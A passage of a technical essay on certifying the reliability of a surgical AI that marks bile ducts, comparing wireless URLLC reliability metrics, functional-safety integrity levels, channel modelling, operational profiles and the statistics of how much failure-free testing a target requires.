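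Neither measure can replace the other. An availability of 99.9999% allows about 32 seconds of downtime a year, which could be one 32-second outage or 32,000 interruptions of a millisecond each. 3GPP specifies both measures for many uses, including robotic surgery. *Joint Analysis of Channel Availability and Time Based Reliability Metrics for Wireless URLLC* argues generally for considering them together. *Applying Reliability Theory for Future Wireless Communication Networks* adds interval reliability, the probability that a link works throughout a stated period, which for a patient is the length of the operation.

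Allowing for survival time can make a service's calculated availability much higher than the reliability of its link. A 3GPP table covers the case where the survival time equals the interval between messages, so the service fails only after two consecutive losses. A packet reliability of 99.9% then gives a service availability of 99.9999%, and 99.999% gives 99.99999999%. This calculation squares the loss probability, which is valid only if losses are independent, an assumption 3GPP calls unrealistic "in many cases". With the 10% clustering above, the second availability figure falls from ten nines to about six.

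An AI certificate could likewise state how long a wrong output can persist before it becomes dangerous, as the half-second allowance does for the duct marker. Assessors can apply such a limit when they score recordings, but it offers little protection against silent failures during an operation. The robot's timer starts when an expected message fails to arrive, so a wrong outline that arrives on time does not trigger it.

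### Dangerous failures per hour

Once the assessor has defined a dangerous event, the certificate must state how often it may happen. The most widely used scale is the four safety integrity levels (SILs) in IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, which is the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. For a safety function that operates continuously or on frequent demand, each level corresponds to a band of dangerous failures per hour. The last column converts each band to a rate per output for an AI that gives 30 outputs a second, or 108,000 an hour, assuming that every dangerous output counts as a separate failure.

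| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Dangerous failures per output |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻¹⁰ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | about 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | about 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻¹² |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | about 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻¹³ |

At 108,000 outputs an hour, a limit of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour, the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3, allows about 10⁻¹² per output. That is ten million times stricter than URLLC's 10⁻⁵. "Five nines" is far short of a safety-grade figure for a component that produces outputs continuously, because an AI with a dangerous failure in one output per 100,000 would have about one an hour, some 100,000 times the limit even for SIL 1.

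The per-output figure overstates the difficulty, though, because most wrong outputs are not dangerous and wrong frames come in runs. Counting events gives a more realistic target. Suppose the duct marker shows a wrong outline once in 100 hours of use, a sharp instrument is close by in 5% of those cases, and the surgeon fails to notice in 10% of those. The rate of dangerous, unnoticed events is

0.01 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 5 × 10⁻⁵ an hour

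which is five times the upper limit of SIL 1. To reach that limit, the AI could show a wrong outline no more than once in 500 hours. To reach 10⁻⁷ an hour, it could do so no more than once in 50,000 hours.

This calculation is only as accurate as its last two factors, and multiplying them assumes that the surgeon's lapses are unrelated to the AI's. But the AI is most likely to err where the anatomy is confusing, which is also where the surgeon is most likely to be misled. A surgeon who has watched the AI get 200 operations right may also check it less carefully in the next one. TR 5469 cautions that human oversight sometimes fails to reduce a risk enough and can add new ones. Its example is a driver who doesn't know there is black ice and takes over from an automated vehicle because it seems to be driving too cautiously. A manufacturer that includes the surgeon's vigilance in its calculation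 should therefore measure that vigilance while the surgeon is using the AI.

IEC 61508 has two limitations for an assessor. It does not apply to medical equipment that complies with IEC 60601, the safety standard for that field, so its bands are a useful scale for a surgical robot but not a requirement. Its calculated failure rates also cover only random hardware failures, such as a chip burning out. For design mistakes, which it classes as systematic failures, it prescribes development methods that become stricter with each level rather than a calculated failure rate.

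An AI's errors are mostly systematic. A trained model will generally make the same mistake every time it receives the same image, but which images it receives is a matter of chance. An AI failure rate therefore depends on both the model and its inputs, and the same model could have a different rate with another hospital's patients. TR 5469 describes extending probabilistic methods to the operating environment in this way as "relatively novel".

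### What ISO and IEC ask of AI

TR 5469 describes how to set a target failure rate for an AI function. The developer starts from the failure rate allowed for the whole system, derives an acceptable rate for the AI function, and justifies the derivation. The target rate and the desired confidence then determine how much test data the developer needs. The report does not specify a required failure rate for AI components or include a table that converts a model's error rate into a SIL. As the certification firm Nemko explains, a technical report gives guidance, not requirements, so it could not impose a rate.

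According to TR 5469, testing yields a statistical confidence interval for an AI's maximum error under a given distribution of inputs, rather than a hard upper bound on its error rate. Even this requires test data that sufficiently resemble the data in use. 3GPP's device test is also statistical, but a laboratory can reproduce the specified signal on demand, which makes the resemblance much easier to achieve. ISO and IEC add that accuracy, the measure developers usually track during training, is not generally enough to establish safety.

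A good number would not be sufficient for approval either. ISO and IEC sort AI technology into three classes:

- **Class I:** engineers can develop and review the technology under existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards cover only part of what it needs, but engineers can identify further methods to fill the gap.
- **Class III:** no known set of methods reduces the risk sufficiently.

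They expect deep learning models, the likely basis for a duct marker, to fall more often into Class II or III. Statistical evidence can support the case for a model in either class, but it does not by itself move the model into an easier class.

A second scale, the usage level, reflects what the AI is used for. If the robot automatically stopped its scissors at the edge of the marked duct, the AI would be making decisions within a safety function, which is level A1. If the outline were only advice, it would probably be level C, which covers AI that is outside any safety function but can affect one indirectly. The same model with the same error rate could therefore need different evidence in two products.

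ISO and IEC are replacing the report with a technical specification, TS 22440, which will contain requirements. Part 1 covers processes, methods and architectures for AI in safety functions, for use alongside existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body, DIN. BSI, the British standards body, says the series applies to all types of AI, with specific detail on machine learning. Part 3, on examples of application, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, a page from the Serbian standards body, ISS. None of these descriptions includes a numerical failure rate for AI, and the wording of Part 1 suggests that manufacturers will continue to take their targets from their own industries' standards.

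### Measuring the packet or the task

The duct marker's definition counts failures in the surgeon's task, whereas URLLC counts them in packets. Some wireless researchers want their own field to define failure by the task too. Han, Sun and colleagues, in *Flexible and dependable manufacturing beyond xURLLC*, argue that ever stricter packet targets are running into physical limits. A retransmission at least doubles the delay, and stronger error correction makes each message longer. They distinguish three layers, measuring transmission by packet errors, control by stability and deviation from the intended state, and the application by time between failures. The application layer is the one that matters in a factory, and a good controller can keep it working through some packet losses.

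Their general measure of performance reliability is

R(t) = P(X(t) ∈ D)

where X(t) is the system's performance at time t and D is the set of acceptable values. For a URLLC packet, X could be the delay and D everything up to 1 ms. For the duct marker, X is the distance between the outline and the reference, and D everything up to 2 mm. One formula therefore covers both, provided someone can measure X. Han and colleagues also point to a measure called the age of incorrect information, which takes account of wrong values as well as late ones. Its counterpart in surgery would be the time a wrong outline has been on the screen.

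They cite a study of automated driving as evidence that the layers interact. The best safe distance between vehicles came from a compromise between update frequency and packet reliability, rather than from maximizing either one. They concede, however, that engineers do not yet know enough about how errors pass from one layer to the next. Without that knowledge, nobody can calculate an operation's reliability from the reliability of its link.

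Palhano raises another objection to the packet measure. A checksum reduces all the receiver's information about a message to pass or fail, so one wrong bit can cause the receiver to discard an otherwise intact message. He simulated a sensor that sends four coordinates in 32 bits over a fading link. When the receiver passed on its best estimate of each coordinate instead of discarding damaged messages, the mean squared error fell by 43 to 77%, depending on signal strength.

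Palhano would still keep exact checking for software updates, cryptographic keys and discrete commands to machines, and he warns that relaxing it could let errors through undetected. A surgical robot would need both approaches, since it can use a slightly inaccurate hand position but not an approximate instruction to close a clip. Passing on estimates also carries a risk that the mean error does not measure, because the robot can detect a discarded message but may not detect a bad estimate.

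The case for keeping packet measures rests on who can calculate them and who can answer for them. Karnam, John and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability Modeling for Beyond-5G Mission Critical Networks Using Effective Capacity*, build a packet's reliability from quantities that a network designer controls. For a single attempt,

R = (1 − probability of excessive delay) × p₁ × p₂

where p₁ is the chance that the device decodes the control information telling it how to read the data, and p₂ the chance that it then decodes the data. Even with no delay at all, a 99.999% target requires each of the two to succeed about 99.9995% of the time. A designer can act on that result without knowing whether the packets carry hand positions or meter readings.

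A network operator can also accept liability for a packet-level figure. A failed operation may involve the surgeon, the robot, the AI and the network, and a task-level figure alone would not show which was at fault. This matters for the enforceable guarantees that Soldani and colleagues propose, so packet measures, combined with survival time and time between failures, are still the right terms for a hospital's contract with its network operator.

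The AI equivalent of the packet figure is an error rate per frame, which helps developers compare versions of a model but is a poor measure of the risk of injury. The certificate should instead limit dangerous events per hour or per operation, and state the definition of failure beside the number. If the definition changes, for example from a 2 mm tolerance to 3 mm, the old figure no longer applies and the assessor must rescore the recordings.

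## Choosing test conditions that match real use

A failure rate holds only for the conditions in which someone measured it. Suppose the duct marker shows a wrong outline once in 500 hours at the hospital that supplied the test recordings, and once in 50 hours at another hospital, where more patients have inflamed gallbladders. Both figures can be correct, because each is an average over that hospital's mix of cases:

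overall failure rate = Σ (share of use in each condition × failure rate in that condition)

An assessor needs to know how often each condition occurs as well as how the system performs in it. Radio engineers have standard models of the conditions a signal meets, but AI assessors have no equivalent. Even the radio models, which describe ordinary conditions well, are much weaker on the rare ones that determine whether a link reaches 99.999% reliability.

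### What a channel model contains

A channel model is a set of formulas for generating artificial radio conditions, so that engineers in different companies can test their designs against the same ones. 3GPP's model covers frequencies from 0.5 to 100 GHz, and its July 2026 version appears in Europe as ETSI's *Study on channel model for frequencies from 0.5 to 100 GHz* (2026). It combines three effects:

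- **Path loss** is the average weakening of the signal with distance.
- **Shadow fading** is a random adjustment for large obstacles such as walls and machines.
- **Fast fading** is the rapid rise and fall that occurs when copies of the signal, reflected from different surfaces, reinforce or cancel one another. Moving the antenna by a few wavelengths can change it completely.

For a factory where the antennas have a clear view of each other, the average path loss in decibels is

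31.84 + 21.50 log₁₀(distance in metres) + 19.00 log₁₀(frequency in GHz)

At 10 m and 10 GHz with a clear direct path, the average path loss is 72.3 dB, so about one part in 17 million of the transmitted power arrives. The simulator adds shadow fading with a standard deviation of 4.3 dB. If something blocks the direct path in a sparsely filled factory, the average loss rises to 78.5 dB and the standard deviation to 5.7 dB.

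Each kind of place needs its own model parameters. ETSI's list of scenarios includes city streets, offices, shopping malls, suburbs, factories, links between vehicles, stadiums and gyms, but no hospitals. The nearest match to an operating theatre may be the indoor office, which the model represents as a room 120 m long and 50 m wide with a base station every 20 m. An operating theatre is far smaller, full of metal equipment and sometimes lined with lead.

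The 6G evaluation narrows the choice further by testing HRLLC only in a factory hall. Two of the other environments Lee lists, a dense city and a rural area, include vehicles, but evaluators will use those to test immersive communication, such as interactive video. A technology could therefore meet the HRLLC reliability requirement without anyone simulating it on a road. Outsiders cannot yet check how closely the simulated hall resembles a real one, because ITU (2026) restricts the draft evaluation guidelines to its registered users.

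### How much data lies behind the models

More than 80% of the data behind 3GPP's original model came from frequencies below 6 GHz or above 24 GHz, according to *Measurement Campaigns, Datasets, and Curve Fitting Used by 3GPP* (Poddar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). That left a gap from 7 to 24 GHz, where much of 6G may operate. 3GPP spent 2024 and the first half of 2025 checking the model against new data for this range. A dozen companies or partnerships contributed data on city streets, but only three contributed data on factories.

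Rauf, Umra and colleagues (2026), in *Wideband Channel Measurements in the Lower FR3 Band (6–12 GHz)*, measured the signal at 165 positions in a production hall in Bochum, Germany. At the 135 positions with a clear view of the transmitter, the average loss agreed with the formula in 3GPP's model to within about 2 dB, but the shadow fading was only 1.4 to 1.7 dB, against 4.3 dB in the model. Part of that difference arises because Rauf and colleagues pointed narrow-beam antennas directly at each other, whereas the model assumes antennas that receive from all directions.

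The other 30 positions were behind an industrial robot. The robot added an average loss of 10.3 dB at 6.5 GHz and 13.0 dB at 11.5 GHz, removing 90 to 95% of the power. Directly behind it, the extra loss was about 20 dB, or 99% of the power. A surgical robot's arm could do the same to a badly placed modem, and it would move in and out of the signal path during the operation.

However, these measurements provide little information about rare failures. Rauf and colleagues kept people and objects out of the measurement area for about two minutes at each position, and they averaged the signal over a wide band of frequencies to remove fast fading. Both are sensible ways to measure average loss, but they exclude the brief, deep fades that make packets fail. *Mid-band Propagation Measurements in Industrial Environments* (Runtti, Virk and colleagues, 2025) similarly estimates large-scale properties,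 such as path loss and the spread of delays, from 254 radio links in a Danish production laboratory. A few hundred links are enough to estimate an average but too few to show what happens once in 100,000 transmissions.

### Why rare fades are the weak point

A deep fade occurs when the reflected copies of a signal almost exactly cancel. Engineers often describe a signal with no dominant path by the Rayleigh model, in which the probability that the received power falls below a level y is

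P(power < y) = 1 − e^(−y/λ) ≈ y/λ when y is small

where λ is the average power. The power is therefore below a hundredth of its average about 1% of the time, and below a hundred-thousandth of its average about 0.001% of the time. To promise a failure rate of 10⁻⁵, an engineer has to know how the channel behaves at that second level, where an ordinary measurement campaign records almost nothing.

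The usual remedy is to fit a standard model to the common values and extend the curve to the rare ones. Kallehauge, Kalør and colleagues (2022), in *Delivering Ultra-Reliable Low-Latency Communications via Statistical Radio Maps*, show how this goes wrong. They simulated a signal travelling along seven paths and fitted two widely used models to samples of its power. On an ordinary graph, the fitted curves looked almost identical to the true one. The errors were small at probabilities around 10⁻² but unacceptable at 10⁻⁵, and more samples did not help because neither model had the right shape.

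Angjelichinoski, Trillingsgaard and Popovski (2018), in *A Statistical Learning Approach to Ultra-Reliable Low Latency Communication*, derive the size of such an error. In their set-up, a transmitter samples the channel and then chooses the fastest data rate that should still meet a target failure probability ε. Suppose it assumes Rayleigh fading, but the channel actually follows the Nakagami model, which has an extra parameter m for the severity of the fading. For m between 0.5 and 1, where fading is worse than Rayleigh, the actual failure probability is about

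mᵐ ε ᵐ / Γ(m + 1)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. In the worst case that the model allows, m = 0.5, a target of 10⁻² produces an actual failure rate of 8%, eight times too high. A target of 10⁻⁵ produces about 2.5 × 10⁻³, which is 250 times too high. The same wrong assumption becomes far more costly as the target gets stricter.

If the channel has a strong direct path that the transmitter has no information about, the Rayleigh assumption is instead too pessimistic. The link is safer than promised but slower than it could be.

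A transmitter can avoid the problem by relying on the lowest values it has observed, without assuming any shape for the distribution, but this takes much more data. Angjelichinoski and colleagues find that it needs at least about 1/ε samples, or 100,000 for a target of 10⁻⁵, to meet the target on average over many repetitions of the whole procedure. Guaranteeing with a stated confidence that a particular link meets the target takes almost ten times as many. With the right model, fewer than ten samples can be enough to meet the target on average. Much of what looks like measured reliability may therefore come from the model's assumptions.

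### Estimating the tail from its own data

Extreme value theory offers a compromise. Hydrologists use it to estimate the size of rare floods from records too short to contain many of them. The method ignores ordinary values and fits a curve only to those beyond some threshold. A theorem justifies this: for a wide class of distributions, the amount z by which values pass a sufficiently extreme threshold approximately follows the generalised Pareto distribution,

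P(excess ≤ z) = 1 − (1 + ξz/β)^(−1/ξ)

where β sets the scale and ξ determines how quickly the tail dies away. The engineer needs to estimate only these two numbers.

Mehrnia and Coleri (2020), in *Wireless Channel Modeling based on Extreme Value Theory for Ultra-Reliable Communications*, tested the method in the engine compartment of a Fiat Linea. They collected about a million samples in 30 minutes, one every 2 ms, while the car stood with its engine revving, climbed a ramp and drove on asphalt and stone. Very low values came in groups, so in one version of the analysis they kept only the lowest value from each group. The resulting curve matched the observed tail well. Two conventional models, fitted to more ordinary portions of the same data and extrapolated to the tail, overestimated or underestimated it depending on the portion used. Such extrapolations can misestimate the packet error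 rate by several orders of magnitude, according to *Multivariate Extreme Value Theory Based Channel Modeling for Ultra-Reliable Communications* (2024).

Mehrnia and Coleri also concluded that 200,000 samples were enough to estimate the tail. Their criterion was that estimates from repeatedly resampled data should follow a normal distribution, which shows that the estimate is stable but not that it would hold in another car. They warn that a fitted distribution may not be valid at a different temperature or level of vibration. Angjelichinoski and colleagues similarly conclude that their tail approximation, which needs less data than the assumption-free method, cannot give a strict statistical guarantee.

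The problem is harder still with two receivers, because the engineer has to know how often both fade together. In *FADE*, Valiahdi, Mehrnia and colleagues (2026) recorded a drone's signal at two ground receivers 18 m apart, or about 200 wavelengths. Even so, they found 589 events when both receivers were in a deep fade. With only those events to learn from, a neural network modelled how the two receivers' fades were related and reduced the average error by up to 22.4% compared with earlier methods.

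Some researchers hope to make up for scarce data at one spot by using data from nearby. Although the exact signal changes within centimetres, its statistics are usually similar at nearby points. Kallehauge and colleagues used simulated measurements from 500 locations to map the data rate that each part of a 200 m square could support. *Digital Twin-Assisted Measurement Design and Channel Statistics Prediction* (2026) also uses this similarity to predict the low power levels that cause outages. A hospital could map its operating theatres in this way, but it would need a new map whenever someone moved a large metal cabinet. Kallehauge and colleagues also aimed for a failure rate of 10⁻³, which is a hundred times higher than URLLC's target.

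### Failures that a radio test cannot reveal

Measuring the live network avoids the need for a channel model. An engineer who sends a test message every 10 ms for an hour sends 360,000 messages, and a link exactly at the 10⁻⁵ limit would lose about four of them. But the result applies only to that hour, that position of the robot and that number of other users in the cell. A useful trial would therefore run through normal working days, with staff and trolleys moving about. It would also time each direction separately using synchronised clocks, because halving the round-trip time can conceal a slow uplink if the downlink is fast.

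Even a long trial can miss an event in the core network. At about 12.30 a.m. on 18 September 2025, the Australian operator Optus began upgrading a firewall. For almost 14 hours, many customers in South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and far western New South Wales could not reach the emergency number, Triple Zero. James reports in *Early warnings not heeded in deadly triple-zero outage* that 455 of 605 emergency calls failed. An independent review linked the outage to two deaths, fewer than the three or four reported earlier.

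The Optus upgrade was routine, and planners had assessed it as low risk, according to the Australian telecommunications association TelSoc. The review found at least ten mistakes. Optus gave its contractor, Nokia, the wrong instructions, and Nokia chose a method that shut down key equipment without redirecting calls, according to a report carried by RNZ (2025).

Ordinary calls mostly kept working, according to The Nightly's *Optus triple-0 failure*, although the RNZ report says the fault affected them too, with different consequences. A radio test in Adelaide that morning would therefore probably have found nothing wrong. The operator was also slow to grasp the scale of the failure. In Chisholm's *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*, a senior official says that Optus notified the government at 2.45 p.m. Seven minutes later, it reported that it had resolved the problem and referred to up to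 ten calls.

A phone that cannot place an emergency call on its own network should connect through another operator's, a fallback engineers call "camping on". Many phones failed to do this during the outage. The review called the failure "most troubling" and possibly a problem for the whole industry, and Optus began studying how different handsets behave.

Emergency calls were a tiny share of the traffic, so a success rate averaged over all calls could have looked acceptable while three-quarters of the emergency calls failed. Remote-surgery traffic would also be a small, specially treated part of an operator's network, so a hospital needs results for that service in particular, including during upgrades.

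### The operational profile of an AI component

AI has the same problem with averages. An AI system's operating conditions are the range of patients, scenes, equipment and environments that the manufacturer's reliability claim covers. For the duct marker, they might be planned gallbladder removals in adults, using two named cameras. The operational profile also includes how often each kind of case occurs within that range.

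Suppose an AI fails on one in a million ordinary cases (10⁻⁶) and one in a hundred unusual ones (10⁻²). If unusual cases make up 1 in 10,000, the overall failure rate is

0.9999 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.0001 × 10⁻² ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁶

The rate changes as follows when the same AI meets more unusual cases:

| Unusual cases | Overall failure rate | Share of failures from unusual cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 50% |
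| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 99% |

The failure rate rises fiftyfold from the top row to the bottom, even though the AI is the same. The AI would meet a limit of 10⁻⁵ only where fewer than about 1 in 1,100 cases were unusual. At a hospital where 1 in 100 cases were unusual, cutting the AI's failure rate on ordinary cases tenfold would lower its overall failure rate by less than 1%.

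The calculation also depends on how often unusual cases occur, which is hard to measure. A hospital that performs 500 operations a year will see a 1-in-10,000 case about once in 20 years. The frequency of unusual cases is therefore as uncertain as the frequency of deep fades, and it affects the result just as much.

Engineers have long tested ordinary software according to its operational profile, and industry standards support the practice. In 2022, Dong, Huang and colleagues wrote in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* that this approach was "still in its infancy" for machine learning. They knew of only two recent studies that explicitly considered the profile in testing. Their method estimates the probability that a classifier gets a randomly chosen input wrong. It combines the operational profile with evidence of robustness,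 meaning how often small changes to an input lead to a wrong answer. Testers can use the robustness evidence to learn about inputs similar to each test case, but the estimate will still be unreliable if the profile is inaccurate.

### Why there is no channel model for surgery

Engineers can build a channel model because a receiver responds to a limited number of physical quantities, such as the strength, delay and direction of each incoming path. They can measure these quantities with standard instruments, agree on their distributions and generate as many new examples as they need. 3GPP can use such a model to generate unfamiliar conditions when it checks whether an AI component inside the radio generalises.

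Surgical scenes have no such short description and no single scale of difficulty like SINR, and the features that make them difficult interact with one another. Developers can produce artificial images, but existing recordings contain few rare cases, so an image generator trained on them may represent those cases badly. Someone also has to show that the AI makes the same mistakes on artificial images as on real ones.

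Extreme value theory does not solve this problem either. It works for radio because received power is a single number and links fail when it is very low. An unusual arrangement of bile ducts isn't an extreme value of anything a camera measures, so the theory cannot extrapolate from common anatomy to rare anatomy.

### What happens at a new hospital

Medical AI can lose accuracy even on routine cases when it moves to another hospital. In one test in *WILDS* (2021), Koh, Sagawa and colleagues trained a model to recognise cancer in microscope images of lymph nodes from three hospitals. Its error rate was 6.8% on new images from those hospitals, but 29.7% on images from a hospital absent from its training. One reason was that laboratories stain tissue in slightly different colours. Later training methods that deliberately vary the colours recovered much of the lost accuracy, but developers can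 use them only once they know what differs between hospitals.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, describes a different cause. They trained a model on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34% of the images showed pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health, where about 1% did. Given one image with pneumonia and one without, the model ranked the pair correctly 93% of the time on new images from these two sources, but 82% of the time on images from Indiana University. Zech and colleagues also showed that a neural network could identify the hospital an X-ray came from almost perfectly. A model can therefore score well on the combined data partly by recognising the hospital with more pneumonia, which does not help it on images from Indiana.

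Neither study involved surgery, and both models are several years old, so their error rates are no guide to a current duct marker's. But the studies do show that an assessor has to check for two changes at a new site. The mix of cases may differ, as in the table above, and so may the failure rate within each kind of case. If the certificate gives a separate failure rate for each condition, a hospital can correct for a different mix by combining those rates with its own case numbers. The hospital can detect a change in the rates themselves only by testing the AI on its own recordings.

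For the duct marker, the manufacturer could begin by recording every eligible operation at several hospitals over a fixed period, since choosing only clear or interesting recordings would distort the profile. Reviewers would label each operation by features such as inflammation, earlier surgery, bleeding and camera model, and count how often each occurs. The assessor could then test extra examples of the rare conditions and weight the results by how often each condition occurs in real use, so that the extra examples do not exaggerate the overall rate.

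The manufacturer could also exclude a difficult condition, such as severe inflammation, from the claim. That makes the claim easier to support, but someone then has to notice during the operation that the patient falls outside it. Surgeons sometimes discover severe inflammation only once the camera is inside. In those cases, the duct marker would need to withhold its outline, and the assessor would have to test how reliably it does so.

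## Working out how much testing a target needs

After defining a failure of the duct marker, setting a limit on how often it may happen, and gathering test cases in realistic proportions, an assessor must work out how many cases the AI has to get right to rule out a failure rate above the limit. The arithmetic is the same as for a radio, but a radio handles 1,000 blocks a second, while a surgical AI may need a whole operation for each trial.

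### The failure-free formula

The formula is the one behind the shortest pass in 3GPP's device test. If p is the failure rate that the test should rule out, and α is the acceptable chance of passing an AI that bad, the number n of independent trials that the AI must complete without a failure follows from

(1 − p)ⁿ = α

n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p) ≈ ln(1/α) / p when p is small

At 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(1/α) is about 3, so the AI has to complete about 3/p trials without a failure. If the failure limit p is 10⁻⁵, that is about 300,000 trials, or about 460,000 at 99% confidence.

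A test can also allow some failures if it is longer. At a limit of 10⁻⁵ and 95% confidence, the number of trials rises to about 474,000 if one failure is allowed, 630,000 for two, and 775,000 for three. The assessor has to choose the number of allowed failures in advance or, as 3GPP does, correct for the extra chances to pass.

The failure-free test is the shortest, but an AI that meets the limit can easily fail it. An AI with a true failure rate of 10⁻⁶, ten times better than the limit, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300,000 trials. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would need to be about 58 times better than the limit. For the same chance of passing a test of 1.7 million trials that allows ten failures, it would need to be only about three times better.

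### How long the trials take

The table applies the formula at 95% confidence to four kinds of trial. The last column assumes that 100 hospitals each perform 500 suitable operations a year.

| Limit on failure rate per trial | Failure-free trials | Radio blocks, 1,000 a second | Video frames, 30 a second | Hours of use, one system running non-stop | Whole operations, 50,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
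| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 3 seconds | 100 seconds | 4 months | 3 weeks |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 30 seconds | 17 minutes | 3.4 years | 7 months |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 5 minutes | 2.8 hours | 34 years | 6 years |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 50 minutes | 28 hours | 340 years | 60 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 8 hours | 12 days | 3,400 years | 600 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 3.5 days | 4 months | 34,000 years | 6,000 years |
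| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 5 weeks | 3.2 years | 340,000 years | 60,000 years |

Running many copies of the same system shortens the calendar time, so 1,000 robots would complete 300,000 hours in under two weeks of continuous use. A computer can also replay recordings faster than real time. Most of the effort then goes into obtaining the recordings and establishing the right answers. If three surgeons each spent a minute on each of 300,000 images, they would need 15,000 hours in total.

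The video column looks the most promising for AI only because it assumes that every frame is an independent trial. Under that assumption, a few hours of recording seem to be enough for a limit of 10⁻⁵.

### Why video frames are not separate trials

Successive camera or radar samples are too alike to count as separate trials. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) instead count each decision by a vehicle's safety monitor as one trial, though they note that even successive decisions are only approximately independent.

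Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this, called the design effect. If each operation contributes m frames, then

effective number of trials = total frames / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the within-operation correlation. It is 0 if the AI's success on one frame is unrelated to its success on others from the same operation, and 1 if the AI gets either every frame in an operation right or every frame wrong.

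Filming 1,000 three-hour operations at 30 frames a second produces 324,000 frames per operation, or 324 million in total. If frames from the same operation have a correlation of 0.01, the divisor is about 3,241, so the recordings carry as much information as about 100,000 independent frames.

| Within-operation correlation | Effective trials | Failure rate per frame ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
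| 0 | 324 million | 9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.001 | 1 million | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.01 | 100,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 | 1,000 | 3 × 10⁻³ |

A faster camera would barely help, because the effective number of trials cannot exceed the number of operations divided by ρ. Adding operations raises that maximum, and at a correlation of 0.01, about 3,000 operations would provide the 300,000 effective trials needed for a limit of 10⁻⁵.

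The correction is only a rule of thumb here, because statisticians designed it for estimated averages rather than failure-free tests. It also requires a value for ρ, which the assessor cannot estimate from a test without failures. The assessor might estimate ρ from minor errors instead, such as slightly inaccurate outlines, but serious errors may cluster differently. A more cautious assessor would count each operation as one trial. In that case, 1,000 operations without a failure would rule out only failure rates above 0.3% per operation. Even operations are not fully independent if they share a hospital, a surgeon or a camera.

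A small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly raise the failure rate an assessor has to allow for. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, considered software that passes 100,000 tests without a failure. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, the most cautious reading of the evidence gives a 99% confidence limit of 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ on the failure rate. If the assessor has a 0.35% doubt about independence, the limit rises to 0.1, more than 2,000 times as high.

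A very long run of tests without a failure can start to favour a pessimistic explanation, for instance that all the test cases were easy or that the checking software missed the failures. Software whose test results are perfectly correlated would either pass every test or fail every test, so with a failure rate of 10% it would have a 90% chance of a clean run of any length. Good software with an independent failure rate of 10⁻⁵ has only a 37% chance of passing 100,000 tests in a row. Salako and Zhao point out that a few isolated failures can help, because they rule out perfect correlation.

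### The limits identified in 1993

Two papers from 1993 made the classic argument that testing can't feasibly prove very low failure rates. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so a tester with one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would still be 114 years. If the system processes ten inputs a second, the target equals a failure rate of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input.

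Developers could instead try to extrapolate from how the failure rate falls with each repair during debugging. Butler and Finelli fitted a model of this decline to a program that failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and 0.08% after its sixth. The model predicted that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

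Butler and Finelli identified an exception, a system that receives one input a day and needs only a tenth of a second to test on each. Such a system could reach the same target in about 1.3 years of testing. An AI that reads one scan per patient is closer to this case than an AI that processes live video. But someone must also check each answer, and checking often takes longer than producing the answer.

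Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the problem in terms of what a clean test implies about the future. If an observer starts with no information about a program and it runs for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To justify an even chance of it lasting 10⁹ hours, an observer would have to watch it run for 10⁹ hours without failure.

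Their argument does not show that such targets are unreasonable. Even at a limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures an hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one over 30 years. They did suggest that robotic surgery might need a less strict target, since human surgeons make mistakes and a moderately dependable robot could often reduce the overall risk.

The limit depends on the system and the available evidence, so Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reject some later writers' reading of the earlier paper as setting a fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand. They also say cheap computing has made much longer simulated tests possible, so the main doubt is now often whether the test equipment and the method of judging the answers can be trusted. In the duct marker's case, about 11% more trials make up for reviewing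 surgeons overlooking one failure in ten at random, but no number of extra trials makes up for failures they overlook because the same anatomy confuses both them and the AI.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating SIL 4 software, but also states that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

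### Starting from prior evidence

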